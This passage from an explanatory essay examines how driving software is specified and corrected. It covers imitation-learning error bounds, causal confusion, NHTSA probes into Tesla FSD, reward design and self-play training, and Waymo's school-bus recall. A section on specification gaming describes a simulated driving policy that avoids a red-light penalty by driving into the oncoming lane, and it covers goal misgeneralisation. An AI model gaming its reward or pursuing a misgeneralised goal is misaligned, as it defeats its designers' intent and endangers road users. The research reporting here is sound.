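Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Divide a journey into T steps and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability that the network departs from the human's action at a step, measured in the situations that human drivers get into. Then

total cost for the network ≤ total cost for the human + T²ε.

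The network can make its first mistake at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each. That mistake may take the car into a situation that no human driver recorded, where the network has no example to copy and may keep making mistakes until the end of the journey. One mistake can therefore lead to errors on up to T steps, so the expected number of errors can reach about T × ε × T, which is why T is squared.

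With an error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000. If the car recovered immediately from every mistake, the extra cost would be about 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. At one step per camera frame, 1,000 steps last 28 seconds.

The figure of 1,000 is a worst case, and it is uninformative in this example because the total cost of a 1,000-step journey can't exceed 1,000 anyway. Even a car that never recovered from its first mistake would have an expected extra cost of about 370, because the first mistake usually comes some way into the journey and sometimes doesn't come at all. That is still hundreds of times the cost for a car that recovers at once, but the test in step 4 can't distinguish the two cars because they have the same error rate on recorded drives.

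In real driving, small errors are usually recoverable. A car that has drifted 20 centimetres from the middle of its lane can still steer back, provided the network has learned how. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quantified this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the human takes over immediately afterwards. If ε is the error rate in the situations the network itself gets into, the extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 5, the limit in the example is 5 instead of 1,000.

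The network needs examples from those situations to make few errors in them. Ross and his colleagues proposed a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The half-trained network drives, an expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and engineers add these examples to the data and train the network again. After several rounds, the data include the network's typical mistakes and how to recover from them. The method worked in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros. It is awkward to use on public roads, because the half-trained network has to be allowed to make mistakes there first.

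Later theoretical results are mixed. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that plain copying can do much better than the old bound suggests. If training uses an error measure called logarithmic loss and the network can represent the expert exactly, the gap between the copy's performance and that of a consistent expert grows only in proportion to the length of the task. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copying worse.

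However, a steering angle can take any value, so a policy that imitates a driver is always slightly off, whereas one that imitates a game player can press exactly the right button. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, which is faster than the square of that length. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and consistent and the machine tends to return to stability by itself. Their proof uses two systems that look the same in the recordings but need opposite corrections, so any simple policy that copies the expert well will destabilise one of them. On the difficult example they constructed, applying no control eventually worked better than every learned policy they tried.

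The same work also identifies three remedies. The network can commit to several actions at a time, which is known as action chunking. It can be a diffusion policy, a type of network that generates its actions by gradually refining random noise. It can also learn from data in which the experts' paths are well spread out. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise combines chunking with deliberately varied recordings. Tesla probably gets some of this variety without deliberate effort, because millions of ordinary drivers wander around their lanes and correct themselves, and that would help explain why its cars don't leave the road every 28 seconds.

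### The brake light on the dashboard

More data from varied drivers does not fix a second weakness. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two imagined cars. The first car's network receives images of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second car's network receives the same images with the dashboard covered.

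In the recordings, a lit brake light is an almost perfect sign that the driver is braking, because braking usually lasts for many frames. The first network therefore learns to brake when the light is on. It scores well on recorded drives, where the human driver has already turned the light on by braking. When the network drives the car itself, nobody has braked, so the light stays off and the car continues towards the pedestrian. The second network drives better because it has less information and has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

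The brake light example is often cited as an experimental result, although de Haan and his co-authors ran their experiments on simpler tasks. They used two control problems and three Atari games, and added the expert's previous action to the network's input. In the games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Networks given this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never reached the same level. In Pong, the network given the number predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings more accurately but played worse.

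They also reproduce results by Dequan Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving game, comparing two networks, only one of which was given the car's recent path. That network predicted human driving better, but when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance, needed human intervention more than twice as often (2.9 times against 1.3) and had almost twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied widely between runs. Still, an engineer who chose between the two networks by their scores on recordings would have picked the one that drove worse, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to predict what a learned policy will do.

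De Haan and colleagues addressed this problem by training a single network that could ignore any chosen set of its inputs. They let it act with different sets of inputs and kept the set that produced the best results. On the two control problems, this method found the true causes within tens of attempts. They acknowledged that they had tested it only in simple settings, and there are far more possible causes in a car's camera images than in Pong.

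Later researchers have found the same problem under other names. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also calls it the latching problem and treats the hazard that made the human brake as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists further cases, including the inertia problem, in which a network given the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. According to that paper, each case has needed its own fix, nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another, and the only general remedy is to keep asking an expert what to do, as in DAgger, which is expensive. Some researchers dispute the causal explanation and attribute the problem to the difference between the situations in the recorded data and those the network's own driving creates. The problem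 remains unsolved as of late 2026.

### Red lights and the wrong side of the road

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars with FSD engaged. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The agency had 58 reports, of which 44 were complaints from the public and the rest were crash reports from Tesla or media stories. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

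The reports mostly describe two kinds of violation. In the first, the car ran a red light. Six such cases ended in a crash with other vehicles, and in some of these the car seems to have stopped for the light and then set off while it was still red. In the second, the car moved into an oncoming lane, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn into a road past wrong-way signs. Several drivers complained that the car had given them no warning.

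Because FSD is a level 2 system, the driver is supposed to catch such errors. The agency mainly asked whether drivers can realistically do this when the car does something unexpected with little notice. People are bad at watching for rare failures, as the Tempe crash showed, but here even an attentive driver may have had too little time to react, because a driver waiting at a red light has no reason to hold a foot over the brake.

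By December 2025, complaints had risen to 62. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, set a deadline of 19 January 2026 for answers to a long list of questions. In March 2026, Electrek reported that the investigation was still running, one of three into FSD at the time, and no outcome has emerged since. Another of the three concerns poor visibility, which NHTSA has linked to nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA has upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis, the more thorough second stage of an investigation.

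There is very little public information about why the cars broke the rules. The agency asked Tesla for the causes and the "failure mechanism(s)", so it evidently did not know them. A car might run a red light because the network failed to detect the signal, because it responded to a green light meant for another lane, or because it had learned to set off when neighbouring cars do, which would be causal confusion. In its letter, the agency also asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the violation and covering what the system detected, what it planned and what information it gave the driver. Such a timeline could distinguish a failure to detect the signal from a failure to respond to it, but it would not necessarily explain why the system responded as it did.

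It is also unclear how many of these incidents involved learned decisions. The investigation covers every version of FSD, including those that ran on hand-written code, and the agency had to ask Tesla which software each car was using. The 58 reports also don't establish a failure rate, because most drivers never file a complaint, some complaints may be mistaken, and the agency had to ask Tesla how many miles were driven with FSD engaged.

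Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that the failures were not random. After talking to the state police, the agency thought the problem might be repeatable. It understood that Tesla had since taken action there, but did not say what Tesla had done. Tesla may have corrected a map or trained the network on recordings from the site. If the fix applied only to Joppa, the car might still fail at intersections with a similar layout elsewhere.

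The causes of more recent crashes are also unclear. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that a Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, killing a 76-year-old woman, reportedly while a driver-assistance system was in use. Lambert's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026) describes a fatal crash in New Jersey in which Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on. It is still uncertain whether the system was FSD or the simpler Autopilot, so the crash can't yet be used as evidence about stopping behavior learned from human drivers.

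### The case for learned driving

The main argument for learned driving is that it can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a cyclist carrying a ladder past roadworks while a police officer waves traffic through. The millions of clips used to train a network show people dealing with many odd situations, and the network can respond to a new one based on its similarities to several of these. It can also learn things that are hard to express as rules, such as how gently to brake or when to edge forward at a busy junction.

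Tesla's European filing contains the most detailed recent figures. FSD covered nearly 2 billion miles in 2025. Tesla compared FSD with people driving Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, turned on. Depending on the type of road, FSD had 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile, 74 to 84 per cent fewer emergency-braking events and 83 to 95 per cent fewer episodes of harsh acceleration. It also took corners more gently.

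Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers decide when to use FSD, and if they switch it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the hardest miles are counted as human driving. The figures also measure FSD together with its supervisor, so they leave out collisions that the software would have caused if the driver had not braked in time. Older data give some idea of how much this supervision might matter. In January 2025, Fortune reported data from a tracking website in which FSD went about 40 miles in city driving between critical interventions, up from 21 in earlier versions. The software has changed a good deal since then. Tesla's collision rates are low enough that drivers' choices about when to use FSD may not fully explain them, but the rates don't show how safely FSD would drive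 by itself.

Tesla's tests in Europe avoid some of these problems. Its engineers drove 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributes to FSD. The calculation used earlier for the 10,000 test scenes gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate of such collisions is below about one in 264,000 miles, again when trained people supervise. On fixed routes in six cities, FSD passed more than 99 per cent of some 230,000 tests at crossings, roundabouts and similar places. Tesla counted no safety-critical events in these tests, though up to 2,300 of them may have ended in a lesser failure.

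The evidence for smoothness is therefore better than the evidence for handling rare situations. Harsh braking and acceleration are common enough to count, and a supervisor's interventions probably can't account for such large differences. The fixed-route tests used predefined features of the road, so they didn't test how the system handles surprises. For unusual events, Tesla offers videos of last-second escapes. These show that the network can react remarkably well, but Tesla chose them, and nobody outside the company knows how often the driver took over in similar situations.

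### Copying what people do about the law

By imitating human drivers, FSD also learns their attitudes to traffic law. In the European filing, Tesla asks for permission to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit when the surrounding traffic does. To support the request, Tesla examined 708 moments when the car was speeding and found that in 98 per cent of the high-speed cases the car went no faster than the median vehicle around it. Many drivers would call that sensible, but it means the surrounding traffic partly determines the car's speed, whereas a written rule would have used the posted limit.

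Tesla says that a network of this kind does not fit regulations written as fixed rules. The company has a point, because a ban on crossing a solid line makes little sense when a lorry has broken down in the lane. But a regulator who drops the rule needs another way to know when the car will cross a solid line.

Tesla's driverless taxis have drawn similar complaints. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that in October 2026 the regulator was reviewing a petition covering about 1,000 vehicles. The claims are unproven. If they are true, imitation of human drivers would be an obvious possible cause, as would a deliberate decision to keep up with traffic, but a car might also simply miss the school-zone sign. Each cause would need a different remedy.

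In September 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or brake pedal. A passenger in a Cybercab cannot stop the car as Musk did in the 2023 livestream, when his car was about to run a red light. The day after the rides began, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the design meets federal safety rules, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026).

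### Cars that give reasons

Some recent driving models produce explanations, which might help people spot a bad driving habit before it causes a crash. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, released in 2025, generates its reasoning in words before it plans a path. Its developers used reinforcement learning partly to make the reasoning and the path agree more often, which suggests that they did not always agree without it.

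A caption can match the car's action and describe the scene correctly but still give the wrong reason for the action. Suppose the network with the brake light had learned to caption its actions from human annotators' notes. The annotators would have written "braking for a pedestrian", and the network would produce this phrase whenever it braked with a pedestrian in view, even though the light had triggered the braking. An engineer could test for this by removing the pedestrian from a simulated scene and leaving the light on. If the car still brakes, the pedestrian was not the reason it braked. De Haan and his co-authors used the same kind of experiment to find the true causes in their games.

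FSD's screen shows the driver which traffic signals the system has detected. Some drivers complained that it had shown the wrong signal. NHTSA asked Tesla, among other things, about conflicts between what the system indicates to the driver and what it plans to do. Even a correct display can do harm if the car then acts differently, because a driver who sees a red light on the screen will reasonably expect the car to wait.

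### Answers to the four questions

Tesla specified FSD's early behaviour at stop signs in seven written conditions, and anyone who read them could have foreseen the first rolling stops. It specified the behaviour of the end-to-end versions mainly by choosing which human driving to copy, with extra training on full stops because regulators demanded them. Tesla could estimate how often the network would fail in familiar situations, but high scores on recorded drives did not guarantee good driving, and some drivers had no warning before their car ran a red light. A supervising driver could intervene, sometimes with very little time, but a passenger in a Cybercab has no steering wheel or brake pedal. Tesla switched off the written rolling stop and changed the training data to correct the learned one, but the car still rolled through a stop sign in Musk's demonstration. Tesla also acted on the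 failures at Joppa, but the public record does not show what it changed or whether the change helped anywhere else.

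## Driving learned from rewards: reward design and self-play

Tesla's network learned to drive by copying people. In reinforcement learning, the car has no human driver to copy, so its behaviour depends on how heavily the designers' reward function penalises a crash, a delay or running a red light. Researchers have trained simulated cars this way, and others have done the same with fighter aircraft.

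### The price of a crash

Suppose a finished trip earns 100 points, a crash costs 1,000 and staying parked earns nothing. If p is the chance of a crash, driving earns on average

100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p.

This is positive whenever p is below 1 in 11. Even with a penalty ten times the size of the reward, driving therefore scores higher than parking when one trip in twelve ends in a crash.

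American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, or one crash in roughly 83,000 trips of 10 km. For the formula to rule out anything worse, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 8.3 million points. But an untrained policy crashes constantly, so with a penalty that large its best option is to stay parked, and it may never learn to drive.

The trained car may drive far more safely than the threshold allows, because training still favours safer driving. A car that never crashes averages 100 points, while one that crashes on every twelfth trip averages about 8. The threshold matters most when safety and progress conflict.

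### Nineteen papers and eight checks

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied this kind of arithmetic to published research. They collected every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added some from respected autonomous-driving venues, for a total of 19. They arbitrarily picked ten to study closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. They then applied eight checks, though not every paper gave enough information for each one.

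| Check | Result or example |
|---|---|
| Does the formula reward behaviour instead of outcomes? | At least 13 of 19 papers |
| Does it rank two drives in an order people would reject? | 7 of 9 |
| Does it accept more risk than people would? | 9 of 9 |
| Has a policy learned to exploit a loophole? | A racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
| Does it leave out something important? | Example: progress counts but passenger comfort does not |
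| Does it count something twice? | Example: separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Is the published description incomplete? | 9 of 10 |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway through its trip. Seven of the nine formulas gave the car that crashed a higher score. This can happen when a car earns points along the way. If it earns 50 points for half a trip and loses 40 for crashing, it ends up 10 points ahead of the parked car.

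For the third check, they calculated how many kilometres per crash would make driving and parking score equally under each of the nine formulas. They compared these distances with the crash rates of American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most, and with a rough estimate for drunk drivers of that age. Even under the strictest formula, driving scored as well as parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers.

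These systems were research prototypes, one of which played a racing game, so they were not about to be used on roads. The researchers also had a reason to set low penalties, which keep a policy early in training from learning to stay parked to avoid crashes. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the policy improves. Otherwise, the low penalty is the only written record of how bad a crash is considered to be.

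The first check is for reward shaping, the practice of adding points for behaviour that usually helps, so that a policy learns faster. One paper's reward function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Shaping can also create loopholes. A car that gains points for approaching its destination and loses none for moving away can collect points indefinitely by driving in circles.

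There is a safe way to give such hints. As *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) recounts, Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that extra rewards of the form

γφ(s′) − φ(s)

leave the best policy unchanged. Here φ is a score for each situation, s is the situation before a step, s′ is the one after it, and γ is the discount. With γ near 1, a car that drives in a circle loses on the way back almost exactly what it gained on the way out. Eight of the ten closely studied papers clearly used shaping, and none of them discussed a guarantee of this sort.

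### 1.6 billion kilometres against copies of itself

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on a far larger scale. Their team at Apple built Gigaflow, a simulator that represents road users, from lorries to pedestrians, as boxes on a map. Up to 150 of them share a world, and one neural network controls them all. Each observes the positions and speeds of its nearest neighbours but not where they are heading. This method is called self-play because the policy learns among copies of itself, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves.

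Gigaflow ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The team put the cost at less than $5 per million km, which works out to less than $8,000 for the run.

The reward function has nine terms. A driver earns a point for each waypoint or destination it reaches. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing and crossing a line at a red light, and a tiny amount for each moment it spends moving. Smaller terms depend on its position and angle in the lane and reward it for moving forward. A collision costs

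α + 0.1v,

where v is the speed in metres per second and α is a weight between 0 and 3. The simulator drew α and most of the other weights at random for each driver and passed them to the network as inputs. The network therefore learned many styles at once: some drivers were cautious, others often ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. To get a safe driver afterwards, the team set the weights to safe values, with no retraining.

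With cautious weights, the trained policy drove more than 3 million km in simulation between incidents, although by the arithmetic above even the safest values appear to encourage reckless driving. A crash at 10 metres per second subtracts 4 points, and a trip earns at most 4 points for waypoints and destination together. If we ignore the smaller terms, driving scores better than parking on average whenever the chance of a crash is below one half.

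This is because avoiding a crash usually reduces the total reward very little. The discount was 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so waiting three seconds lowers the value of a future point by about 1 per cent. A crash deducts 4 points and forfeits the future point too, so waiting three seconds is worthwhile to avoid even a 1-in-500 chance of a crash. Knox and colleagues' risk check can show that a reward formula doesn't match what people want, but it can't be used to predict how often a trained car will crash.

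### Benchmarks without human examples

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of them. It averaged 94.7 on three sets of CARLA routes, where the best earlier system averaged 88.3. It scored 93.8 against 92.2 on nuPlan, and 99.2 against at most 94.3 on Waymax, though the team devised the Waymax score. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The team reviewed all of them and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, another car swerved into the policy's car or the scene began with two road users already overlapping.

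The benchmarks define good driving differently. CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while nuPlan does not penalize it. The nuPlan and Waymax scenes come from recordings of real streets, but their traffic was simplified because a formula for keeping a safe distance controlled the speed of the surrounding cars.

The figure of 3 million km comes from a different test, in which copies of the policy, all with cautious settings, drove among one another without the random disturbances used in training. The human average of 829,000 km per police-reported crash comes from roads with drunk drivers, ice and burst tyres, so the comparison is weak evidence of which driver is safer on a real street.

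### How human the driving became

The Gigaflow policy learned to take turns where lanes merge, to make multi-point turns when a road was blocked, and to change its route because of an obstruction 156 metres ahead. It learned these manoeuvres without scripts or examples of human driving. On a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, it scored 0.62, about halfway between a policy that never moves (0.50) and recorded human driving (0.72).

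The policy still had human guidance through its reward function. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this function minimalistic, but Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned terms and consider that laborious. Several terms describe how people drive, such as keeping to the lane and accelerating gently, so Gigaflow seems to have replaced examples of human driving with descriptions of it.

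Cornelisse and colleagues removed most of those descriptions. Their cars earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The cars learned to reach their goals, but they drove very fast and through narrow gaps. Among replayed recordings of human traffic, they caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenes. The researchers then trained a small network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving and penalised the self-play policy for departing from that network's behaviour. The collision rate fell to 0.7 per cent, or 0.6 per cent with three hours of recordings. Using human data also reduced the share of collisions above 15 mph from 23 per cent to 2 per cent, but the cars left the road slightly more often.

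Self-play can also produce conventions that work only among copies of the same policy. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them. They set up 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road yielded in 59 per cent of the meetings. When they hid the give-way lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one of the 63 meetings. The cars had learned to avoid each other but not who has priority, whereas a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

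It is less clear how much self-play itself contributes. In *DriveZero* (2026), a policy trained with only recorded and rule-based traffic did about as well as one trained among copies of itself.

### What simulation leaves untested

Gigaflow gives its policy the positions of nearby road users directly, with some noise and some information missing. A real car must estimate those positions from its sensor data, and the first failures in the Tempe crash occurred at this step. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception.

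Real vehicles also respond imperfectly to commands. Sisask and colleagues found that their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, which is itself a simulator, until training included random errors in steering and acceleration. Benchmarks that replay recorded drivers also can't show how people would respond to a car that drives a little strangely, because the replayed drivers follow their recorded paths whatever the new car does.

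Researchers have begun to extend self-play to driving from camera images. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on exact positions with Gigaflow-style rewards. They used it to teach a second network that received simple camera-like pictures, then adapted that network's vision to real camera images. The adapted network narrowly led a photorealistic benchmark, but on average it completed only about half of each route.

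### A red light and the oncoming lane

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the reward function but defeats its purpose. Knox and colleagues object that both names imply the policy is at fault, when it has correctly optimised a flawed formula. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward from flaws in the training environment, such as a bug that lets a policy skip the task, and notes that the two overlap.

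Sisask and colleagues used a driving simulator that represented a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the intersection. A car lost points if it crossed the line while it was red. They found that some cars got through the intersection without a penalty by steering into the oncoming lane, which had no line, and driving towards the traffic.

The researchers watched 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16 per cent to this detour. In most of the rest, the light had changed after the car crossed the line, which CARLA counts as a violation but their own formula did not. They had already set the penalty weights to the highest values used in training. A larger penalty for crossing the line would have increased the incentive to take the detour, which carried no penalty.

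Gigaflow penalized running red lights in much the same way, as far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, but its policy committed very few violations. Its network was about ten times as large and was trained on different maps. An engineer who read the reward formula closely might have found the loophole, but could not have predicted from the formula alone which of the two policies would exploit it.

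### The right reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also go wrong when the reward function is right. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy learns a goal that fits its training situations and then competently pursues it in situations where it is the wrong one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains the first experimental demonstrations. In one, researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that always lay in the upper right-hand corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still navigated new mazes skilfully, but it went to the corner. During training, going to the cheese and going to the corner had earned the same reward.

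An engineer can tell the two failures apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the original reward function. The car in the oncoming lane scores well, so its reward function needs to be fixed. Changing the reward function would not help the mouse in the empty corner, which already scores nothing and needs to train in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

More varied training may not be enough to fix this. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze out of 1,000. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses only 0.1 per cent of its average reward, so training does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that focuses on a policy's worst-case regret, the gap between the best possible score in an environment and the score the policy gets there. In that one maze, the mouse's regret is as large as it can be.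 In grid-world experiments, ordinary random variation led to goal misgeneralisation, while methods that prioritised high-regret environments resisted it better, though not perfectly. Gigaflow also relies on random variation, so it may have the same problem, but a city map differs too much from a grid world for these experiments to show that it does.

Gigaflow's designers even used a mismatch between reward and learned behaviour to their advantage. Discounting reduces the value of a reward the longer a driver has to wait for it. Suppose 4 points lie just beyond a red light, and the penalty for crossing on red is 1 point, the highest used in training. Running the light then earns more discounted reward than waiting if it will stay red for more than about 86 seconds. The team therefore kept red lights in training to ten seconds or less, so that drivers with a high penalty never had a reason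 to run one. In the benchmarks, the policy also waited at much longer red lights, as people want it to, even though running them would earn more discounted reward.

### Can designers inspect, tune and limit the reward?

Defenders of reward functions can point out that designers can read them. Anyone can find the penalty for running a red light in Gigaflow's formula, whereas Tesla's engineers can't look up the penalty for a rolling stop in millions of video clips. Knox and colleagues' checks mostly require arithmetic, and engineers can apply them before training starts. In Gigaflow, engineers can also change the driving style after training by changing a weight.

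Changing the reward weights changes how the cars drive, within limits. In Sisask and colleagues' training runs, collision weights ranged from 0 to 1, and 49 per cent of collisions involved at least one car with a weight below 0.1, compared with about 19 per cent expected if collisions were unrelated to the weights. But raising the penalty for leaving the road made no visible difference once its weight passed a quarter of the maximum.

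According to Knox and colleagues, designers who tune a reward formula until the car behaves well have fitted it to the situations they watched, and its effects elsewhere are unknown. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a more systematic approach. People compare pairs of drives, and a program uses their choices to correct the formula only where it awarded too many points, though this still depends on somebody seeing the bad drive.

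Some goals are also hard to express as a formula. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that objectives can conflict and that they depend on region and weather. Even progress is hard to capture. Knox and colleagues imagine one taxi that always drops its passenger halfway and another that cancels half its trips but completes the rest. Both make the same average progress, but nobody would choose the first. Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for being inside a junction on red, which should close their loophole, but they have not yet found a general way to calculate whether a car gave way at a line. They suggest learning such behaviour from human drivers.

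Hard limits are the strongest reply to worries about badly designed rewards, because they don't depend on the policy having learned the right thing. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system for driverless lorries that combines human driving data with self-play. Its learned planner proposes several paths, and a separate layer called Guardrails rejects those that fail collision checks or other basic constraints. This is the company's own account and contains no test results. Such a layer could stop a car from driving into a visible obstacle to earn reward. It would probably still let the car use an empty oncoming lane to get round a red light, unless another rule covered oncoming lanes. That rule would need an exception for passing a broken-down lorry. Collision checks also rely on the car's perception and on a prediction of what others will do.

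The reply therefore addresses only part of the problem. A readable formula makes a loophole easier to trace and fix once people have seen it, and hard limits can contain dangers that designers anticipated. But reading the formula does not reveal a misgeneralised goal, because in that case the formula is correct. To find such a goal, designers have to test the policy in situations unlike those it trained on.

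### Answers to the four questions

Designers specified the goal through both the reward function and the simulator, where the width of a stop line and the length of a red light affected what the policies learned. They could calculate in advance which trade-offs a reward formula favoured, but Knox and colleagues showed that researchers often had not done so. They had no way to tell from the formula alone whether a policy would find a loophole or learn a different goal. Researchers corrected bad behaviour by changing the reward, varying the training or adding human data. Self-play cars caused about two thirds fewer collisions when researchers added thirty minutes of human driving data. The proposed repair for the red-light detour has not yet been tested. All these experiments took place in simulation, where engineers can stop a run at any moment and nobody gets hurt, so they provide no evidence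 about intervention on the road.

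## Correcting a driverless fleet: Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs level 4 taxis on public streets with nobody in the driver's seat, so its staff have to correct the cars remotely. They can change the software, restrict where and when the cars drive, or send advice to a single car. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo changed the software within two months, but a year later NHTSA was still asking whether the change had worked.

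### A year of violations

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended from the side, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of such a bus. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop sign. NHTSA opened an investigation based on this one report, as described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that there had been other incidents.

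Most of the publicly documented cases of Waymo vehicles passing stopped school buses come from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on its buses. The dates below come mainly from Waymo's recall filing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025) and *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News), which quotes the district.

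| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases new driving software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | First violation that Waymo later traces to this release |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its first investigation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs corrected software in all affected cars |
| 20 November | The Austin district complains of five violations since 5 November |
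| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| Mid-January 2026 | The district's count reaches 24, including a violation on 12 January |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

The five violations in November are weak evidence against the new software, because Waymo was still installing it for most of that period and some of the cars involved may have had the old version. The violation on 12 January is stronger evidence, since by then Waymo had updated every car.

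In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025). In a recall, a manufacturer formally declares that a product has a safety defect and provides a remedy. For privately owned cars, this normally starts the repair. Waymo, however, owned all 3,067 vehicles and had finished updating them three weeks before it filed, so the recall didn't lead to any repairs. It put Waymo's explanation on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check.

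Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA's November 2026 query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, and the query could end with a new recall or without further action. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

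### Getting out of the way of a bus

Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from obstructing "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. For example, a Waymo car should move if it is blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out. Waymo told NHTSA that these features had not caused the school bus problem before the August release, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. With the new predictions, a car that was waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was obstructing the bus, and drove on to clear the way. The corrected software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over waiting for the bus.

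As in the Tempe crash, a sensible feature became dangerous in combination with another part of the software. An engineer could have approved the priority features and the new prediction method separately. Finding the fault before release would have required testing them together in a scene where the software predicted that the driver of a stopped school bus wanted to move.

Waymo's monitoring caught the first violation, but engineers identified the underlying behaviour only in October, while studying why such events had become more frequent. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to issue the fix without waiting for the next regular release. The last car received it eight weeks after the first known violation. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. The filing does not mention reverting to the software from before August, which would presumably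 have removed the fault along with every other change in the release.

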